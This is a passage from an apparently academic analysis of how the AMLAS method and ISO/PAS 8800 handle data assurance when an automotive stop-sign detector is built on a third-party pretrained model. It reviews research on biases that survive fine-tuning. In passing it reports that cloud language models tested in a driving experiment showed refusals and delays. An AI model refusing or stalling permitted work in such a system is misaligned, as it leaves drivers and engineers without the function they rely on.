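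          and accurate.
```

Each step has a clear reason, and a reviewer could trace the synthetic images back to the 95% figure. Hawkins does not say how many heavy-rain samples would have been enough. He reports a robustness result only for haze, which stands in for fog. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim was to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he does not relate that haze level to a visibility distance or to human performance.

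The dataset may also have too few real images. It has about 52,000 from German roads in 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class if the classes are balanced. About 970 per class remain after the developers set aside 20% for internal testing. With one sign in each image, a typical class would have too few real development images to include even one of each of the 1,296 combinations of conditions possible when glare in the dark is excluded. Real images are also mostly taken in ordinary weather, so synthetic ones would probably have to supply most of the rare combinations.

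### Where the specification and AMLAS differ

| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Developers build the datasets and keep a log; a separate team holds the verification data | No named party in the data requirements as Hawkins restates them |
| Data properties | Four fixed types | The project identifies them; Abbaspour and colleagues list nine |
| Coverage | Measurable dimensions of the setting, which the examples turn into combinations to count | The input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances |
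| Gaps | Developers explain why each is acceptable | Developers specify countermeasures and report remaining limits to the vehicle's engineers |

The two approaches are compatible enough for Hawkins to organise his use case around AMLAS's four properties instead of the longer list. The use case therefore has no data requirement on independence, although people outside the development team create the verification data.

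Neither approach sets a figure for sufficient coverage. ISO explains in the specification's introduction that the range of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements on the process or the product. The specification instead offers principles, and each project must write its own argument from them. Two manufacturers could follow it with very different amounts of data from foggy conditions, and an assessor would have to judge each argument on its merits.

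The bigger practical difference between AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 is how they handle a gap that nobody can close. Both have engineers go back to earlier stages, but ISO/PAS 8800 also requires them to report the gap to the vehicle's engineers. If heavy rain stays too rare in the data, the manufacturer could switch the function off in heavy rain. Hawkins mentions a similar limit for fog. This works well for gaps that the developers have found by counting. If the gap is in a supplier's pretraining data, the integrator has no reason to restrict anything until a test or an accident reveals it.

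### Pretrained models and other companies' data

ISO lists the trained AI model as an example of an AI element within the vehicle and sets no condition on who trained it. A stop-sign detector bought from a supplier and run in the car is therefore in scope. If the model runs on a supplier's servers instead, the specification covers the vehicle's interactions with it but not its development. This is probably the case for cloud-hosted language models like those Feakins and colleagues tested with Talk2Drive.

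The public contents list has no heading on pretrained models, reused datasets or the division of work between companies. The paid text may still cover them under broader headings, such as the general requirements on safety management in clause 7. The more detailed contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft includes "Transfer learning" among the safety measures for training. The topic gets about a page at most, in an informative annex, so it is guidance rather than a requirement. This placement suggests that the drafters saw transfer learning mainly as a way to improve a model, but the heading alone doesn't show what the page recommends.

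Two of the requirements that Hawkins restates bear indirectly on whether the standard covers pretraining data. Clause 10 requires developers to train their models on "the training dataset", and clause 11 applies to the datasets "used in the development of the AI system". Read literally, the phrase in clause 11 includes pretraining data, since the model would not exist without it. A narrower reading would include only the datasets that the developer controls.

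The BSI use case follows the narrower reading in practice. Its detector starts from an autonomous truck's network, as in the AMLAS example, and the use case gives no evidence about the truck's images for any of the five data requirements. Hawkins says the use case does not address every requirement, so this is not an official interpretation. Still, an integrator that copied the example could complete all four of the clause's work products without learning anything about the data used to train its starting weights.

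In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey from just before the specification appeared, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that an integrator who fine-tunes a model cannot rely on the supplier's validation results. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in their view makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. This is right for evidence about how the model behaves, but evidence about the pretraining data would still hold. For example, a record that the truck's cameras never filmed in fog stays true however often the weights change.

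Reused datasets are easier to assess than reused weights because the integrator can inspect the data. Abbaspour and colleagues compare several public driving datasets with the nine properties. They find that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset explicitly address integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability, but address completeness and representativeness only partly or implicitly. This is unsurprising, since completeness depends on the roads and weather a dataset is meant to cover. The nuScenes data come from Boston and Singapore, so a manufacturer using them for Britain has to make its own argument that they are complete and representative for British conditions.

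The tools used to create and check datasets can also rely on pretrained models. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a label-checking system built on two of them, SAM and OpenCLIP, and Hawkins's synthetic rain and glare come from a generative model whose origin he does not give. If such a tool handles damaged signs poorly, its errors could pass into the integrator's own datasets, the data it is supposed to understand. According to ISO's summary of the specification's scope, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Hawkins's remedy is to check random samples by hand, which is sensible for common faults but could easily miss a fault that appears only in a rare combination of conditions.

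ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which has rules for components developed without a known vehicle. But the data requirements that Hawkins restates do not divide duties between a model's supplier and the company that installs it.

### The 2026 revision

ISO has already begun to replace the specification. In June 2026 its catalogue marked the 2024 edition for revision, and ISO has registered a project called *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1: Definitions and concepts*. This is planned as a full International Standard and the first part of a series. Its scope begins in almost the same words as that of the current specification.

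The same ISO working group started two technical reports on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is listed as a collection of applications, which could include a model from an outside supplier. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* might give more detail on how much coverage is enough. All three projects are at an early stage, and their titles do not mention pretrained models or suppliers.

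## Which data claims fail for a third-party pretrained model

Suppose the stop-sign developers replace the truck's network with a general vision model that an outside supplier trained on a huge collection of web photographs. They fine-tune it on their own labelled road images and keep a separate set for verification. Checking each claim in the AMLAS data argument shows which ones the developers can still make.

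The top claim, G3.1, covers the development, internal test and verification data. The integrator collects the last two itself, so it can argue for them as before. The development data are harder to argue for because, under AMLAS's definition, they include the supplier's photographs as well as the fine-tuning images.

In this section, a claim is false if it contradicts something the integrator already knows, unsupported if it may be true but the integrator has no evidence for it, and weakened if only some of the evidence remains. The integrator has to drop or rewrite a false claim but could keep an unsupported one with better evidence.

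Whether unseen images can make a claim false depends on its wording. A claim about every image fails if a single unseen image contradicts it. If the known images already include at least one showing each condition, a claim that such images exist remains true, because unseen images only add to the set. A claim about proportions may or may not hold once the unseen images are counted.

### Whether the requirements are sufficient

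Claim G3.2 is that the data requirements are strong enough to make an acceptable model possible. The expected evidence is the data requirements justification report, which the integrator can still write because it concerns the requirements, not the datasets.

Fifty thousand road images might be too few to train a detector from scratch but enough to fine-tune a model that already recognises edges and shapes. They would then be sufficient only if the supplier's photographs had taught the model useful features, a requirement that nobody has written down.

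How to write that requirement is unclear. Applied literally, DR4 would require equal numbers of every Highway Code sign from a collection that consists mostly of people, animals and furniture. Nobody has a rule for what mixture of such photographs makes the best starting point for a stop-sign detector. Paterson and colleagues consider how to justify the four data properties an open question even when developers choose the data for one task, so seeing all the photographs would not answer it.

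A detector that passes its tests shows that an acceptable model was possible, so G3.2 is weakened but not lost. This applies only to the version the integrator tested. If the supplier replaces that version, the integrator has to show it again for the new one.

### Relevance and accuracy

In the AMLAS example, the developers support the relevance claim by comparing cameras and removing images with foreign signs. The integrator can do the same for its fine-tuning images, but DR1 covers all images and DR2 covers all road signs in them. A supplier that advertises a general vision model reveals that its collection goes far beyond views from a car, and photographs from the web will almost certainly include American and German signs. The integrator can therefore know, without seeing the images, that the development data as a whole does not meet either requirement.

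Irrelevant images in the pretraining data may be harmless or even useful. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues) describes how developers of radiology devices typically start from networks that learned shapes, edges and objects from general photographs. The integrator could therefore replace the claim "all the images are relevant" with "the irrelevant ones do no harm", but would need separate evidence for that claim.

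McDermid and colleagues suggest asking, when a model moves between countries, whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that both countries use have the same meaning and the same size, so that detection distances carry over. Size matters for SR1, which requires detection within 80 metres. If British stop signs were two-thirds as wide as those in the supplier's photographs, a British sign at 80 metres would look as small as one of the supplier's at 120 metres. To find out whether this is a problem, the integrator has to know which countries' signs the supplier used.

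A supplier might instead sell a detector that it trained only on road scenes. The integrator could not then call the relevance claim false, but would have no support for it either without knowing which country the scenes came from or which camera recorded them.

The accuracy requirement, DR3, is that each bounding box encloses the whole stop sign. The supplier may have trained its model on captions, or on one label per photograph, and then there are no boxes to check. A broader requirement that the labels be correct would still apply. But the integrator's evidence, staff training and random checks, covers only its own labels, so the claim is unsupported for the supplier's labels.

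St John Lynch and colleagues expect any pretrained model to have some built-in bias and to have absorbed some false information. Their example is BERT, a Google language model trained on large text collections, such as Wikipedia, that might include statements like "an alkaline diet cures cancer". A vision model could learn a similar error from captions that call every red road sign a stop sign.

Fine-tuning offers some protection against labelling errors in the supplier's data. Developers often replace the network's final layers, which connect most directly to the old labels, so scattered errors should matter less than badly drawn boxes in the integrator's data. A consistent error is more worrying because it could teach the earlier layers to ignore a difference between two signs that the detector must later tell apart.

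### Completeness and balance

DR5 requires samples for each viable combination of conditions. Paterson and colleagues would demonstrate this with a table that has a row for each image and a column for each level of each feature. One row in their illustration records an image with low rain, no fog and glare at 60 degrees. The integrator can fill in this table only for its fine-tuning images.

If the integrator's own images include every viable combination, the development data as a whole do too, whatever the supplier's photographs contain. Completeness is therefore the only one of the four properties that the integrator could establish without knowing anything about the pretraining data.

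In practice, the integrator probably won't have the images. In Hawkins's BSI use case, a typical sign has fewer real images than there are combinations of conditions, so the developers would have to fill the gaps with synthetic ones. If the integrator relies on the supplier's photographs instead, it can't support a claim that they cover any particular combination, such as a damaged sign in heavy rain at night, although a large web collection may well include some foggy stop signs.

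Having every combination in its own images lets the integrator show that DR5 is met, but not that the fine-tuned model has learned enough from those images.

Balance is harder to establish from one part of the data. Suppose the integrator has 970 images each of stop signs and give-way signs, and the supplier's data includes 50,000 images of stop signs and 500 of give-way signs. Together they have 50,970 images of stop signs and 1,470 of give-way signs. Adding the integrator's balanced images reduces the ratio from 100:1 to about 35:1, but the combined data is still heavily unbalanced.

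DR4 requires exactly equal numbers, which a web collection will almost certainly not provide. A more sensible requirement might only rule out large imbalances, but the integrator would have no evidence for that either. It could not correct an imbalance by collecting more examples of give-way signs, because it would not know whether those were underrepresented or how many to add. Similarly, in medicine, researchers found the shortage of female patients in DeepMind's kidney data because they could analyse the data. A hospital that received only the model's weights could not have done so.

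### The log of collection decisions

Claim G3.3, that the datasets meet the data requirements, also relies on the data generation log. An integrator can keep this log for its own fine-tuning data, but at best it receives a partial account of how the supplier built the original dataset.

Even someone with all the supplier's data could not fully reconstruct the missing log. They might find no night-time photographs, but could not tell from the images whether the supplier had removed them as poor quality or had never found any. The difference matters to the integrator because a supplier that filtered out dark images may also have filtered out foggy ones.

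Hawkins and colleagues want the data log to include an explanation of how the datasets meet the data requirements. Even a meticulous supplier's log would lack this explanation, because the supplier did not know about DR1 to DR5 and so could not have made any of the logged decisions in order to satisfy them.

### The claims at each level of access

The table gives the result for a general vision model, taking the development data as a whole.

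| Claim or record | Interface only | Weights | Weights and published data | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements are sufficient (G3.2) | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Relevance (G3.4) | False | False | False, but the integrator can describe the mismatch | False, but the supplier may describe the mismatch |
| Completeness (G3.5) | Unsupported | Unsupported, unless the integrator's own images cover every combination | The integrator can check it | Weakened, as it rests on the supplier's records |
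| Accuracy (G3.6) | Unsupported | Unsupported | The integrator can check a sample | Weakened, as it rests on the supplier's records |
| Balance (G3.7) | Unsupported | Unsupported | The integrator can count, and will probably find it false | Weakened, as it rests on the supplier's records |
| Log of collection decisions | Missing | Missing | Partial, if the publisher documented its choices | Partial, if the supplier kept one and shares it |

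Having the weights allows fine-tuning and many kinds of analysis, but it barely improves the data argument, and only on completeness. An integrator with the weights can fine-tune the model on its own images to fill some gaps in the development data, whereas an integrator with a sealed camera unit can use its images only as test data.

The contract column assumes that the supplier kept useful records and agreed to share them. Otherwise, the entries in the interface or weights column apply, depending on what the integrator received.

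G3.3 holds only if all four properties hold, so if any one of them is unsupported, G3.3 and G3.1 are unsupported too. The integrator can legitimately keep a narrower version of G3.1 that covers only its own datasets, but it would then need a separate reason to believe that the supplier's data did not make the detector unsafe.

### Knowledge, purpose and control

These results have three causes, which need different remedies. The integrator does not know what the pretraining data contain. Nobody collected the data to meet the integrator's requirements. The integrator also cannot change the data used to train the model it received.

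ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, is a good test of which problems publishing a model and its training data can solve. Anyone can download its weights, and researchers can also obtain ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train the standard version. ImageNet contains about 14 million images, according to St John Lynch and colleagues, but the standard weights were trained on a subset of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. An integrator therefore first has to establish which images its copy was trained on.

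The integrator could then look for stop signs. The 1,000 categories include "street sign" but not "stop sign", and the labels do not record rain, fog or glare. Stop signs may also appear in the background of photographs in other categories. Because the dataset is published, the integrator can fill these gaps by checking the images manually. At ten seconds per image, a full check would take about 3,600 hours, which is laborious but possible. A smaller random sample would give useful estimates for everything except rare conditions.

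A failed data claim can be repaired only for properties that somebody thinks to check. For example, a count of foggy images would not reveal that most of them came from a single city. *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems* (Hu and Prakash, 2024) warns that hidden bias in open datasets and pretrained models can be a significant problem for safety assurance. Hu and Prakash, who work for the chipmaker SiMa.ai, offer this as a consideration for developers and do not measure how often such bias causes failures.

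Publishing a training dataset does not change the purpose for which it was collected. ImageNet's creators wanted a broad resource for research on object recognition, so an integrator who inspects its photographs still cannot claim that they were collected to address the hazard of missing a stop sign at a British junction. Some suppliers state the limits of their models' purpose. St John Lynch and colleagues quote Microsoft's warning that its healthcare models are for research and model development, and not for clinical use as they are.

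If the integrator can see the data, having collected it for a specific purpose is only a modest advantage. British stop signs in fog are just as useful when nobody set out to film them, as long as an inspection finds enough of them. But an inspection can only confirm the properties on the integrator's list. A team that collects data with a hazard in mind also makes many smaller choices, such as where to park the camera car, that may help with conditions nobody listed. For published data, the lack of purpose is probably the least serious of the three deficits.

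Control is more important, because AMLAS relies on improving the data when tests reveal a weakness. An integrator whose detector fails in bright sunlight can add sunlit images to its fine-tuning data, but the ResNet-50 weights it downloaded stay the same. Deleting a misleading photograph from its copy of ImageNet does not change them either.

The integrator could retrain the network on an improved ImageNet. ResNet-50 is small enough for many companies to do this, but the pretrained model would then be their own, and they would be responsible for all its data. For larger models, the cost rules this out for most integrators. St John Lynch and colleagues cite the computing power, energy and large datasets needed to train from scratch as reasons why developers choose pretrained models.

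One deficit can also occur without the other. For example, a supplier could collect images to the integrator's specification but keep them secret, so the data would be collected for the integrator's purpose but the integrator would not know what it contained. The supplier would have to agree to this before training the model, because a later contract can't change what it collected.

### Datasets that AMLAS lets developers reuse

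The best objection to the analysis so far is that AMLAS never required developers to collect all their own data. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly allow a team to reuse existing datasets that suit the context. Paterson and colleagues call such reuse common and ask for an argument that the data are suitable. Their example uses German images for a British car. If that is acceptable, an integrator might ask why a supplier's photographs should be treated differently.

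Under Note 17 of the 2021 guidance, developers should justify transferring existing data to the new setting and explicitly state any assumptions about its relevance. Note 16 allows data from a system that is similar but not identical to the intended one, such as video from an experimental version of a vehicle, if the developers explain why the data are still valid. Developers may also leave gaps in the data where better data would be impractical or too expensive, if they give a clear rationale.

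A developer who reuses the pedestrian dataset JAAD did not choose its crossings and cannot send the original team back to film more. Hawkins and colleagues still accept it as development data, although its labels need extra checks and its limited range of crossing types may need to be justified. So the data argument does not fail just because the dataset was not collected for the developer's purpose or under the developer's control. An integrator using ResNet-50 could fairly claim the same treatment for ImageNet, but would have more to explain, because JAAD at least shows pedestrians on roads.

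The reply has less force when nobody on the project has seen the data. The developer can justify JAAD's limited range of crossings only because somebody examined the data and found the limit. Other examples in the guidance rely on similar knowledge. A team that uses American hospital data for a British prognosis system should describe how the populations, policies and equipment differ. If non-medical staff captured medical images outside a hospital, the team must argue that neither the setting nor the staff's inexperience affected the images. In both cases the team knows where the data came from and how they were collected, and it can examine the records or images.

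An assumption such as "The supplier's photographs are relevant to British roads" arguably meets the wording of Note 17, which calls for assumptions, but it does not satisfy two of the AMLAS requirements. Notes in AMLAS are for clarification, while the requirements use the word "shall". Data validation shall check all three datasets against the data requirements, and the developers shall justify the discrepancies they identify. An assumption produces no validation results, and the integrator cannot justify a discrepancy that it has no means of identifying.

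The provisions for reuse therefore cover published data, and perhaps data that a supplier documents in enough detail for someone to check, but not data that the integrator knows only as "a large collection of images".

Another way to defend the integrator is to keep the supplier's photographs out of the data argument. Paterson and colleagues introduce the truck's network in stage 4, model learning, where developers record their choice of starting weights in a model development log. Training has to start from some set of weights, and a team that starts from random weights does not need to show that those weights cover fog. On this view, pretrained weights are a better starting point, and the fine-tuning images are the only development data.

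The comparison fails because random numbers carry no information about roads. Paterson and colleagues choose the truck's network because they expect its weights to be close to the ones the detector needs. The truck's images have therefore already contributed to the detector's training, and the data argument is meant to examine the data used in that training. Moving the decision to stage 4 would change which log it appears in, but the entry would still contain only a belief that the driving scenes are similar.

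### Traceability from data to tests

The researchers at York who developed AMLAS and related methods recognise the problem. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that safety-critical industries normally assure machine learning throughout its life, from data collection to model testing. A car manufacturer could previously require developers to follow good practice at each step, but it has minimal control over how a supplier develops, trains and tests a large language model, and the supplier may not have followed any process specific to cars. Feakins and colleagues call the move from traceable data to web-scale data a fundamental shift, and conclude that many established controls may not apply as neatly.

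For this point, Feakins and colleagues cite their 2025 paper, *What's Your Context*, which covers closed-source general-purpose systems in settings from clinical chatbots to the explanation of driving decisions. The arguments in both papers rest on how suppliers build such models. The Talk2Drive experiment in the later paper found refusals and delays but did not test whether better traceability would have prevented them.

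Their account concerns language models, so not all of it applies to a stop-sign detector. A detector has a narrow range of outputs, and an engineer can say whether each one is correct. The loss of traceability still applies, because it comes from the lack of control over data and training.

For the stop-sign detector, an engineer loses traceability to the pretraining data in both directions. Going forwards, the engineer can trace a missed sign in heavy rain through the requirements to particular rainy images in the fine-tuning data, but not to the supplier's photographs. Going backwards, if verification shows that the detector misses faded signs, the engineer can check whether the fine-tuning data include enough of them. If they do, the cause may lie in the pretraining data, which the engineer can't check, or in the network or the training method.

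McDermid and colleagues consider better traceability between upstream and downstream safety fundamental to assurance and to deciding who is responsible for what. Ideally, they would like the supplier's safety analysis to identify failure modes and other information that the integrator can use in its own hazard analysis. If the supplier reported that its model often misread faded signs, for instance, the integrator could test for this and collect more examples. However, this would link the integrator's hazards to the model's known weaknesses rather than to the training data, so claims about the data's completeness and balance would have no more support than before.

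Feakins and colleagues expect measures around the model, such as choosing it carefully and monitoring it in use, to become more important as a result. The integrator still has its fine-tuning data and can trace every requirement on that data from the hazard to the image.

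## Arguing from the fine-tuning data

An integrator that cannot support claims about the supplier's photographs may prefer to argue from its own images alone. The strongest version of this argument is that, although the received weights, unlike random numbers, carry information from the supplier's data, fine-tuning on enough well-chosen road images will keep what is useful and overwrite what is wrong for British roads. If so, the integrator can leave the pretraining data out of the safety case and apply DR1 to DR5 only to its own images.

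Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, give a further reason to focus on these images. Harms usually depend on the context of use, so the integrator is better placed than the supplier to foresee them. Changing a few thousand fine-tuning images also takes far less work than changing a supplier's millions of training images.

### The truck's weights in AMLAS

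Paterson and colleagues reason similarly about the truck's network. They infer from the similarity of the driving scenes that the network's weights will be close enough "to allow for faster learning without compromising the safety requirements".

Similar scenes make faster learning likely, but the claim about safety needs more support. Two networks can have nearly identical weights and still disagree about one rare kind of image. The scenes may also differ in ways that matter for stop signs. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, and a truck that drove mainly on motorways would have passed few stop signs.

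Claim G4.6 in the AMLAS argument for model learning is that the model's parameters are appropriate for meeting the safety requirements. The evidence for this claim is the model development log, so the belief about similar scenes could end up as the only support for the starting weights. When developers combine training techniques in a new way, Paterson and colleagues also require them to demonstrate that the combination still works as expected. A similar demonstration for inherited weights would make the log much stronger evidence.

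### SMIRK and transfer assurance

The best-documented independent use of AMLAS avoids the problem by training from scratch. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The team trained the detector, a network with about 7.5 million parameters, "without any pre-trained weights", so the safety case had no inherited data to justify. This was practical because the ODD was deliberately minimal and the simulator could produce as many labelled images as the team needed.

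Even with full knowledge of the data, the team could not predict how the detector would behave. The developers chose a confidence threshold that gave a false-detection rate of 0.1% per image on the development data, where the only object other than a pedestrian was a cylinder. The internal test data contained cones and spheres instead, and the rate within 80 metres rose to 0.42%, too high for the requirement. A second network that rejects images unlike the training data reduced it to 0.012%. The development data had not determined how the detector would respond to a cone. In a fine-tuned model, the supplier's data may help determine the response in such cases.

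Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, come closer to the integrator's situation. They want developers to be able to retrain a model without repeating the whole of AMLAS, and propose three stages:

1. The developers build the model and its safety case, then derive monitors from the assumptions in that case. If a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, for example, a monitor would detect voices that do not sound adult.
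2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want to improve the model, engineers assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict the system's operation instead of retraining it.
3. If they do retrain, they repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. After adding a new type of object, they would justify the new images and labels, but might not need to re-examine the older data or the layers that training left unchanged.

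An integrator cannot treat fine-tuning as an update of this kind, because transfer assurance starts from a model that already has a full safety case, including a data argument. A supplier's general vision model has no such case for road signs. Picardi and colleagues also warn that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data will affect a model, and they acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring a model trained in increments.

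### The hidden premise

The weights of the finished detector depend on three things:

θ₁ = T(θ₀, D, s)

Here θ₀ is the received weights, D is the fine-tuning data, T is the training process, and s is the training settings, such as which layers may change and for how long. The pretraining data produced θ₀, so they still contribute to θ₁ however carefully the integrator chooses D.

An argument from D alone therefore implicitly assumes that the fine-tuning data determine how the detector behaves throughout the ODD. Taken literally, this assumption contradicts the reason for using a pretrained model, which is that a good θ₀ gives a better detector than a random one. A more defensible assumption is that the choice of θ₀ can improve the detector but cannot make it violate its safety requirements anywhere in the ODD.

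A simple model shows how even this version can fail. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, consider a linear classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total z into a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When it learns from an example x with correct answer y, it changes its weights w in proportion to

(y − σ(w·x)) x

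The part in brackets is a single number, so each step can move the weights only in the direction of x. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes.

Suppose x has two features. The first measures how closely part of an image resembles a stop sign, and the second measures the amount of fog. Supplier A's model has a weight of −3 on fog, and supplier B's has a weight of 0. The integrator fine-tunes both models on clear images until the weight on the first feature reaches 2.

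| Image | x | Probability from A's model | Probability from B's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, clear | (1, 0) | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 |
| Stop sign, foggy | (1, 1) | σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, A's model misses the sign in fog and B's detects it. The fine-tuning data were identical, and no test in clear weather would reveal the difference.

Foggy images in D would correct A's weight, and DR5 already requires them. Features that nobody listed are a more serious difficulty. A linear model that took in a whole high-definition frame would have over six million weights, and fine-tuning on 50,000 images could change them in at most 50,000 independent directions. The model would keep the supplier's values in more than 99% of directions. That percentage is not an estimate of risk, because most of those directions correspond to patterns that will never appear on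 a road, and real detectors are not linear. But the example suggests that inherited faults are likely to remain in the model's response to whatever the fine-tuning images leave out.

### Three ways to fine-tune

The fine-tuning method also affects how much of the supplier's model remains. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A method that needs less computation freezes the supplier's network and trains only a new output layer, which turns the network's internal features into answers for the new task. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to some layers.

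For one layer with weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000. The integrator then trains 16,000 weights instead of a million. For any layer input x where Ax = 0, the output (W + BA)x equals Wx, the output of the supplier's original layer. The adapter's correction depends on at most eight independent directions in the layer's input.

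| Method | What the integrator trains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every layer | Nothing by design, although some weights may barely move |
| New output layer | The last layer | All the features that the last layer receives |
| Low-rank adapter | A small correction to chosen layers | The original matrices, and each layer's response where the correction is zero |

The premise is hardest to defend for a frozen network. If its features do not distinguish a faded stop sign from a faded no-entry sign, no new output layer can separate them, however many good images the integrator collects. Adapters probably fall between frozen networks and full fine-tuning, but the experiments below compare only those two.

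### Inherited faults that survive

Salman and colleagues tested whether a network's biases persist after it learns a new task. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The network learned to treat a person as a sign of a dog. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new images of each animal, none of which showed people. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether they had fine-tuned all the layers or only the last.

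No photograph in the new set was misleading, and an inspection for a link between people and dogs would have found nothing wrong. The network kept the old link because the new data did nothing to remove it.

Salman and colleagues found the same effect in faults they had not created. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to associate a chain-like pattern with the category "chainlink fence". After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten categories that do not include fences, laying the pattern over test images skewed their predictions towards one of the new categories. The skew appeared with both full fine-tuning and frozen layers, but not in networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

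The finding is relevant to the stop-sign detector because temporary fencing is common around roadworks. None of the six features in DR5 concerns fences, so the integrator's images could satisfy every data requirement and contain hardly any fences. It is unknown whether a fine-tuned detector would then miss signs near fences, because Salman and colleagues overlaid the pattern artificially and did not test road scenes. An integrator could check for this fault quite easily, but someone would first have to think of it.

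### Correcting faults with fine-tuning data

The results are much better when the fine-tuning data address the fault. Wang and Russakovsky trained one network to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, and others to recognise features such as hats. They fine-tuned each network to recognise new attributes and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, starting from the gender network made the result more biased for only four of 11 attributes.

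For two of those four, they also varied the amount of data. The best evidence for the integrator's argument is that the choice between the gender network and a less biased one made almost no difference to the results once there were about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

The mixture of images in the fine-tuning set also affected the results. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a popular pretrained model to detect bags under the eyes. When women made up 20% of the people with the attribute in the fine-tuning set, the gap in false-positive rates was 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points with no loss of overall performance, and raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points with a small loss.

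They found a similar effect for under-represented objects. They fine-tuned networks on 128 images of household objects and tested them on Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs from homes in many countries and income groups. When 10% of the fine-tuning images came from Dollar Street, a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, and one pre-trained on a more geographically varied dataset reached 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. Improving the fine-tuning set therefore raised accuracy more than improving the starting model, although all three accuracies are far too low for a safety function.

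Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a more optimistic conclusion than Salman and colleagues because they trained every layer. That explains part of the difference. In the earlier study, an age classifier with frozen layers kept its bias even when the new data had equal numbers of men and women. Salman and colleagues also planted an artificial marker, and spreading it evenly over the fine-tuning images removed its effect only if all the layers could change. But the links to people and fences survived full fine-tuning as well, and in those cases the new data did not contain the misleading feature. The results fit the linear example: full fine-tuning can correct a fault if the images include cases that contradict it, but often does not if they don't.

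To include such cases, the integrator has to know or guess what the fault is. Wang and Russakovsky chose the bias in advance and could measure it. They also recommend fine-tuning sets that deliberately differ from the conditions of use, to compensate for the supplier's data. This makes DR4 difficult to write, because the right requirement for the integrator's data then depends on data the integrator cannot see. For example, if the supplier's photographs contain 100 stop signs for every give-way sign, equal numbers in the fine-tuning set may be the wrong target, and the integrator might need more give-way signs than stop signs.

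### Good features that fine-tuning damages

Full fine-tuning can also perform worse than training only a new output layer when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They used ten pairs of datasets in which the second test set differed from the fine-tuning data, for example by containing sketches instead of photographs.

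| Method | Average accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | about 86% | about 69% |

An integrator that tested only on images like its own would choose full fine-tuning over a frozen network, which would lower accuracy on unfamiliar images by seven percentage points.

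Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a small linear network. A numerical example illustrates their explanation. Suppose a pretrained network responds to signs in clear weather and in fog with strengths (1, 1), and the output layer multiplies these by a number v. The correct outputs are (2, 2). If the network is frozen, training on clear images alone sets v to 2, which is also right for fog. If the network can change too and v starts at 0, training on clear images in very small steps ends with strengths of about (1.6, 1) and v at about 1.25. The clear output is still 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, but the foggy output is only 1.25, because fine-tuning on clear images strengthened the network's response to clear signs and left its response to foggy ones unchanged.

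Training the output layer first and then the whole network reduces this problem, because the other layers need to change much less. In the experiments, this two-step method changed the internal features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary full fine-tuning. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not give the same benefit. The advantage of frozen layers depended on good pretrained features and a large difference between the datasets. When the difference was small, full fine-tuning did better on both kinds of data.

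A method that preserves more of the supplier's features keeps useful knowledge about fog but may also keep an unwanted reaction to fences, so the integrator has a difficult choice. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy, not inherited faults, so their results do not show whether the two-step method corrects such faults as well as ordinary full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also change a language model in ways that the data do not suggest. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless material, such as mathematical symbols, could have unintended consequences. Checking each example for errors would not have predicted them. Such failures are less likely in a stop-sign detector because its range of outputs is much narrower, but the finding is another reason not to rely on inspecting the fine-tuning data alone.

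### How much the supplier's images matter

The integrator may not need to know exactly what the supplier's photographs show. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on many image collections and fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in pictures from wildlife cameras. They tested the networks on pictures from cameras in new places, and measured robustness by how much better a network did on these than expected from its score on the familiar cameras.

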